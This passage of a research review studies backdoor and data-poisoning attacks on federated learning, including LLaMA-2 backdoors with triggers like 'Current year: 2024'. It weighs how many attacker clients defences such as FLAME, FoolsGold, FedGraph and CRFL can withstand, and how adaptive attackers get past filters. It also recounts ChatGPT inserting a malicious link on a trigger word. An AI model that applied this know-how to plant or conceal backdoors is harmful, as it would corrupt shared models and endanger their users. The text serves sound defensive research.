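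If FLAME kept accepting 22% of malicious updates, an attacker would need about 18 clients instead of four to get 80 updates into the average over 200 rounds. But the acceptance rate would probably change, because more attackers in a round could make their updates look less like outliers. If attackers made up more than half of the round, their updates would be the norm. Lian and colleagues always used four attackers in these runs, so their results cannot show how the acceptance rate changes with the number of attackers.

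The random draw also sometimes breaks Multi-Krum's assumption. In about 43% of 200-round runs, three or four attackers land in the same round at least once. With unscaled updates, one such round can do little damage, which fits the low success rates.

Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers get past these defences. On CIFAR-10, the server accepted split-trigger updates at the same rate as complete-trigger updates or a lower one, and the split attack had a lower ASR under all four defences. On Fashion-MNIST with clipping and noise, the split attack's ASR was 2.2%, against 66.2% for the complete trigger, but the split attack was already weak on that dataset without a defence.

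Small implementation details can matter as much as the choice of defence. Lian and colleagues' first version applied the defences to the networks' batch-normalisation statistics (running averages that some layers keep), which broke the CIFAR-10 runs. The table shows the results from when they corrected the code and repeated these runs.

### When the honest clients are not the majority

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring how a defence changes the number of clients needed. They varied how many of ten honest clients held poisoned data, and tested three defences. Without a defence, four affected clients were enough for an ASR above 60%. Krum, the rule on which Multi-Krum builds, and FreqFed, which groups updates by their low-frequency components, kept the ASR close to 0% as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. These two filters raised the number of clients needed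 from about four in ten to at least five, and lowered main-task accuracy by one to two points. The third defence, FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before taking a median, did not stop the ASR from rising.

Two of the three defences worked when fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, but all three failed once those clients were the majority. Zhao and colleagues describe existing defences as fundamentally ineffective against poisoned data spread over many clients, which is true of their main scenario, where all ten clients hold some.

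Chen and colleagues obtained the opposite result for FreqFed. With four malicious clients among ten, FreqFed caught only 23% of the malicious updates to LLaMA-2 and wrongly rejected 52% of the honest ones. FLAME did no better, catching 19% (the paper gives 16%, but the five figures it reports average 19%) and rejecting 50% of the honest updates.

Filtering errors can make a defence worse than none. If FLAME keeps 81% of the updates from four attackers and 50% of those from six honest clients, about 3.2 malicious and 3 honest updates remain in an average round. The malicious share of the updates then rises from 40% to about 52%. The average attack success rate for insulting answers was slightly higher with FLAME (74%) and FreqFed (72%) than with plain averaging (68%).

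Differences in the honest clients' data may explain why the same filter succeeded in one study and failed in the other. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every client's data came from the same distribution, so honest updates probably resembled one another and formed the main group. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the data differed between clients and the honest updates were more scattered than the malicious ones, so a filter that looks for the densest group can keep the attackers' updates. The studies also differ in how heavily the malicious clients poisoned their data and how fast they trained, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

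### Similarity as a sign of collusion

If colluding clients send unusually similar updates, the server can treat that similarity as suspicious. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed this defence, called FoolsGold. Sybils are multiple identities that one attacker controls.

In their motivating experiment, ten honest clients each held the images of one handwritten digit, and the attackers trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s. This attack is simpler than a backdoor because it has no trigger. One attacker made the model misread 36% of the 1s as 7s, and adding a second identity raised that to 96%. Only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s, so the two attackers outnumbered it, and the other nine honest clients made little difference. The number of attackers needed therefore depended on how many honest clients held correctly labelled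 1s, and hardly on the total number of clients.

FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over past rounds and compares the totals by cosine similarity. A single update is noisy because each client trains on a small random batch, but the noise averages out over many rounds, so a shared goal becomes easier to detect. The server lowers the learning rate only for clients whose totals resemble another client's. FoolsGold does not require an estimate of the number of attackers or an honest majority, but Fung and colleagues assume that at least one honest client holds data for each class.

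FoolsGold reverses the usual relation between the number of attackers and the strength of the attack. It detects attackers with the same goal by the similarity of their updates, which doesn't work on a lone attacker. Fung and colleagues leave out attacks that scale up their updates, on the grounds that other methods can detect unusual lengths, so FoolsGold alone is not meant to stop a single client that sends an oversized update.

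The method also depends on seeing the same clients repeatedly. In a fleet of phones, where a device may take part only once, the server has little history to compare. Storage and computation also limit the method, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out, because the server has to store the clients' updates and compare every pair. The number of pairs grows from 45 with ten clients to 499,500 with a thousand.

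#### Detecting one, two, three or four attackers

Chen and colleagues' own defence, FedGraph, applies a similar idea within each round. It treats clients as points in a network and connects two of them if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then measures how many neighbours each client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to the rest. A clustering algorithm looks for a group containing more than half of the clients, and the server gives no weight to clients outside it.

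This is one of the few defences with results for different numbers of attackers. The table shows results averaged over the five triggers on LLaMA-2, with all ten clients taking part in every round.

| Compromised clients | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | ASR with FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 85% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | 96% | 2% | 0% |

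FedGraph rejected a lone attacker's update in only about three rounds out of ten, and it rejected honest updates at more than a third of that rate. A lone attacker was too weak to do much even without a defence. Four attackers were strong enough, but FedGraph rejected nearly all of their updates. Chen and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, since a group small enough to avoid detection is too small to succeed.

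With three attackers, FedGraph's detection failed for one of the five triggers, "Current year: 2024". It rejected only 17% of the malicious updates, and the ASR was 34%, about the same as without a defence. For the other four triggers, it rejected 77% on average, and the ASR was 0%. Rejecting only some of the malicious updates can be enough because attack success rises steeply with the number of attackers. With one attacker and the three trigger words together, FedGraph rejected 40% of the malicious updates, yet the ASR fell from 37% to 1%.

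The dilemma depends on the attack needing many malicious clients, as it did in these experiments, where scaling up the updates ruined the model. In image classifiers, a single client with a fitted trigger can succeed, so an attacker may not need a group large enough to detect.

It is also unclear how often colluding clients send similar updates. In Lai and colleagues' handwriting experiments, the updates from ordinary data poisoning were about as scattered as the honest ones. CollaPois updates all point in the same direction, which makes them add up in the average but, by the logic of FoolsGold, should also make them easy to notice.

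Attackers can also tune their updates to a particular filter. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, broke thirteen existing defences this way with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with one. In the same tests, their best defences, which combine a filter with further training on a small clean dataset, withstood an attacker who knew the defence and saw every honest update in advance. The attacker numbers given for the other defences in this section therefore apply only to attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

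### What the server cannot see under secure aggregation

Every filter described so far needs to see each client's update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, gives the server only their sum. The sum is the same whether two attackers each send an update v or one attacker sends 2v, so the server cannot tell how many attackers there are or whether their updates are similar. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes the server does not use secure aggregation.

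Secure aggregation also prevents clipping, because the server cannot shorten an update it does not see. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs as a possible solution, since they let a client prove cryptographically that its update is within the bound without revealing it. In 2019, combining these proofs efficiently with secure aggregation was still an open research problem. Without them, a lone attacker could again replace the model with one oversized update, and extra attackers would mainly raise the chance that at least one is selected.

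Defences that act only on the combined model avoid this difficulty, and one of them has a mathematical guarantee that depends explicitly on the number of attackers.

### A guarantee that shrinks with every attacker

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method that can certify individual predictions. After each round, the server limits the length of the whole parameter vector, rather than of each update, and adds Gaussian noise to it. To classify an input, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and chooses the label predicted by the most copies. If that label is far enough ahead, a theorem guarantees that the attack did not change the prediction, as long as the trigger is smaller than a size called the certified radius.

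The theorem considers m attackers who each attack once, all in the same round, with scaled updates. Leaving out the terms that do not depend on the attackers, and assuming that all of them train with the same learning rate for the same number of steps, the radius is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m \sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_i\, \gamma_i\, r_i)^2}}$$

where $p_i$ is the aggregation weight of attacker i, $\gamma_i$ its scaling factor and $r_i$ the share of poisoned examples in its training batches. If all the attackers are alike, this simplifies to 1/(mpγr). Two attackers halve the certified radius and four cut it to a quarter.

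The formula also agrees with the earlier result on shared scaling. If m attackers divide one scaling factor γ equally, each uses γ/m, the m cancels, and the radius is the same as for a single attacker. Adding attackers changes this guarantee only when it increases their combined effect on the model.

In the experiments, the radius shrank with more attackers, as the formula predicts. The radius was much larger when the server also used a robust aggregation rule, which gave the attackers very little weight. More noise extended the guarantee to larger triggers but reduced accuracy.

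However, the proof of this guarantee assumes a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have. The experiments tested only logistic regression, a single-layer model, on handwriting and loan data. The experiments also used a constant that Xie and colleagues derived for examples whose input changes but whose label stays the same, whereas a backdoor attacker changes both. For an attack spread over many rounds, Xie and colleagues suggest applying the analysis to each attack in turn, but they did not work this out.

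## How many clients could an attacker control in practice?

All of these thresholds and guarantees take the number of attackers as given. In most experiments the researchers choose it, commonly giving the attacker between 4% and 20% of about 100 clients. Dao and colleagues assume the attacker controls 10% of all clients, or 66,000 in their sentiment task. *XFED* (2026), a study of attacks that lower a model's accuracy, tests shares from 1% to 30%, even in a simulation with 10,000 clients. Some shares come from the mathematics of a defence, not from an estimate of how many clients an attacker could control. Fenaux and colleagues allow up to eight malicious clients among 20 because Krum requires 2m + 2 to be smaller than n.

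### One percent of ten million phones

The table shows what different shares of attackers would mean in the mobile deployment that Sun and colleagues consider realistic, where the server selects 100 to 1,000 of ten million phones at random each round. The last column gives the total weight of the malicious updates in the server's averages.

| Share of clients, M/N | Phones controlled, M | Malicious updates per round, n = 100 | Malicious updates per round, n = 1,000 | Weight over 1,000 rounds, Ω |
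|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The four attackers among 100 clients in the earlier example had a total weight of 8 after 200 rounds. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones would need 80,000 rounds to reach that weight, eight times as many as in the longest typical training run.

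With model replacement, one selected client can be enough to insert a backdoor. In the word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight compromised clients, about 0.01% of the total, reached 50% backdoor accuracy. A limit on the length of updates would prevent a single client from replacing the model.

### The case against large coalitions

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the shares of malicious clients that studies usually assume are unrealistic for production systems. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning, which tries to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations,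 so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients.

Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about 25 dollars each and take control of their operating systems, rent a network of hacked devices (a botnet), or build a new one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and Android's device checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with those resources could instead steal logins or commit advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably also control the server.

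The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, so they are expert judgements, not measurements. Expressing them as percentages is also odd, since an attacker's cost depends on the number of devices. At 25 dollars per phone, buying 0.01% of a fleet of ten million would cost 25,000 dollars, and buying enough phones to match 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost 2.5 million. But 1% of a fleet of 10,000 would cost only 2,500 dollars. The limits are therefore much more convincing for the largest fleets than for small ones.

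Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested how much damage attackers with these shares of clients could do. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% poisoned their updates. With robust aggregation or a limit on update length, even 1% of clients being malicious lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. They conclude that large fleets are highly robust in practice.

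Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The CIFAR-10 simulation has 1,000 clients by default, so 0.01% of them is a tenth of a client. For model poisoning at the same share on FEMNIST, the introduction reports a drop of ten points, but the results section reports a drop of about two.

For backdoors, the bigger problem is that the study covers only untargeted poisoning. An untargeted attack has to counteract the honest clients' training, whereas a backdoor can add a behaviour that their data rarely contradict. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that mislabelling data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it has no effect as an untargeted attack even on an undefended system. Their estimate of how many clients an attacker could control applies to backdoors too, but their conclusion that so few clients are nearly harmless does not.

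### What later studies call practical

Later studies have adopted the idea of practical limits but set them much higher. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) credits Shejwalkar and colleagues for its list of practical settings, but puts the limit for data poisoning at 10% of clients, a hundred times their limit.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider it practical for 1% to 10% of clients to be attackers, provided that the server selects clients at random and the attackers do not scale their updates. That is one to ten attackers in their simulations of 100 clients, but would be 100,000 to one million in a fleet of ten million phones.

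They mainly object to experiments that force attackers into every round. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, they calculate that an attacker would need at least 71 clients for a 99% chance of having four or more in a given round. (The exact hypergeometric formula gives 69.) Their other example is less convincing because the 0.001% chance they give for an attack lasting five rounds is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. With ten compromised clients, at least one would appear in each of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

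In these experiments, backdoors remained a threat under practical conditions but became less reliable. On the tabular dataset Texas100, an attack aimed at unusual inputs stayed effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success at every share of attackers. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. Adding attackers did not always improve the attack. On Purchase100, also tabular, DBA reached a high attack success rate at one share of attackers, where clean accuracy also collapsed. The clients' data, devices and connections also varied to different degrees in the idealised and practical conditions, so it is unclear how much of the change came from random selection.

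Chen, Zhao and colleagues also list fourteen federated learning platforms, eleven of which offer no defence against poisoning. On those eleven, the relevant number of attackers is the number needed to succeed against plain averaging, unless the operator adds a defence.

### Fake clients

An attacker may be able to create fake clients instead of breaking into people's phones. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues that one computer can run many simulated Android devices, each of which joins the federation as a client. With 10% fake clients, their untargeted attack lowered accuracy on a shopping dataset by 32%, even though the server used the trimmed mean.

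They also object to judging security by the typical case. When only a few clients are compromised, the server rarely selects one, but if it does so near the end of training, honest clients have little time to repair the damage. A backdoor planted in the last rounds also has little time to fade before training stops.

The disagreement is partly about who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider keeps fake accounts out, and say that a provider that can't should fix this before deploying federated learning. Fake accounts are numerous elsewhere, and their paper cites a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion that year.

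Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, suggest that each view fits different systems. They associate the compromise of less than 1% of devices with well-protected services such as Gboard and Siri. Fake clients could plausibly make up more than 10% of the total in applications built on third-party software, or when models are trained on the users of a social network with many fake accounts.

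Compromised clients cost an attacker far more than fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a device in a botnet costs one dollar and that 1% of such devices have the target application. A genuine client then costs 100 dollars, because the attacker has to buy 100 devices to find one. At these prices, 100 compromised clients cost 10,000 dollars, while the 112 fake clients needed to make up 10% of a federation with 1,000 genuine ones cost 112 dollars. If the prices held at a larger scale, which is doubtful, 100,000 clients would cost 10 million dollars if compromised and 100,000 dollars if fake.

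Fake clients are less effective because they have no real data, but compromising a few genuine ones can make up for much of this. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and a server that takes the median of the updates. Accuracy fell to 10.6% when all the malicious clients were compromised and to 32.8% when all were fake. When the attacker compromised five clients and used their data to generate training images for 244 fake ones, accuracy fell to 11.5%, and the attack cost $500 instead of $20,000. These attacks were untargeted too, so the figures do not measure how well fake clients would plant a backdoor.

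### Poisoned data that honest clients collect

The attacker can also poison clients' training data without controlling any clients. Organisations that fine-tune language models often train on public or crowd-sourced text, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that adding poisoned examples to such data costs at most 100 dollars. The attacker does not pay per client, because many clients can use the same data. If every member of a federation trains on the same poisoned collection, all their updates push the shared model towards the backdoor, as in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment.

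This attacker gives up a lot of control in return. Honest clients train as usual, so nobody scales the updates, adapts the trigger or times the attack, and some clients may filter out the poisoned examples. The method could work for language models trained on public text, but not for a keyboard model that learns from what each owner types, because there is no shared dataset to poison.

An institution's customers are another possible source of poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions where some customers submitted mislabelled records, and assumed that the institutions did not check them. The attack did not affect accuracy, whether the malicious customers were spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few. A trigger hidden in those records might still have worked, since a backdoor does not have to lower overall accuracy.

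### Ten hospitals

A limit of 0.1% is unrealistic for a federation of ten hospitals, where one malicious hospital is already 10% of the clients. An attacker would need to control a million phones to have the same share of a fleet of ten million. Two colluding hospitals would supply 20% of the updates in each average, and four would supply 40%, the share at which the attack on LLaMA-2 described earlier reached an average ASR of 68%.

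Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in this setting because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Several members would have to risk a breach of contract together, or one would have to hack the others and risk prosecution. An outside attacker would have to stay in the hospital's systems during training, whereas a data thief can copy the data and leave. These are good reasons to doubt that a coalition of four would form, but weaker reasons to rule out a lone employee who can alter one hospital's training data.

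Fake identities could be especially damaging in small federations. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) points out that a consortium cannot tell ten hospitals from one adversary with ten accounts. If anyone could register, ten fake hospitals could match ten real ones. Hospitals are licensed, however, so a consortium can check who they are, but a genuine member could still poison its own data.

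An attacker's share of the relevant data can matter more than the number of clients it controls. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious clients in a ten-client federation labelled pictures of circles as donuts. Five malicious clients with just over half the total weight had almost no effect because they held only 21% of the circle pictures, while three that held 64% raised the ASR to 12.6% after 50 rounds. This attack used no trigger, so honest clients' circle pictures contradicted the false labels. Honest clients hold no pictures with an artificial trigger, so a backdoor that uses one would probably depend less on how the data are divided.

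### No incident behind the estimates

None of these estimates is based on a documented attack against a deployed federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on expert opinion, and Mozaffari and colleagues on assumed prices. Zhao and colleagues cite a conversation with ChatGPT as a real case. A user told it to add a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contained a word such as "Firstly", and it did. The example suggests how poisoned text could enter chat logs later used for training, but it does not show that anyone has planted a backdoor in a federated model this way.

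A lack of public cases would not be very reassuring either, since an operator could easily miss a successful backdoor.
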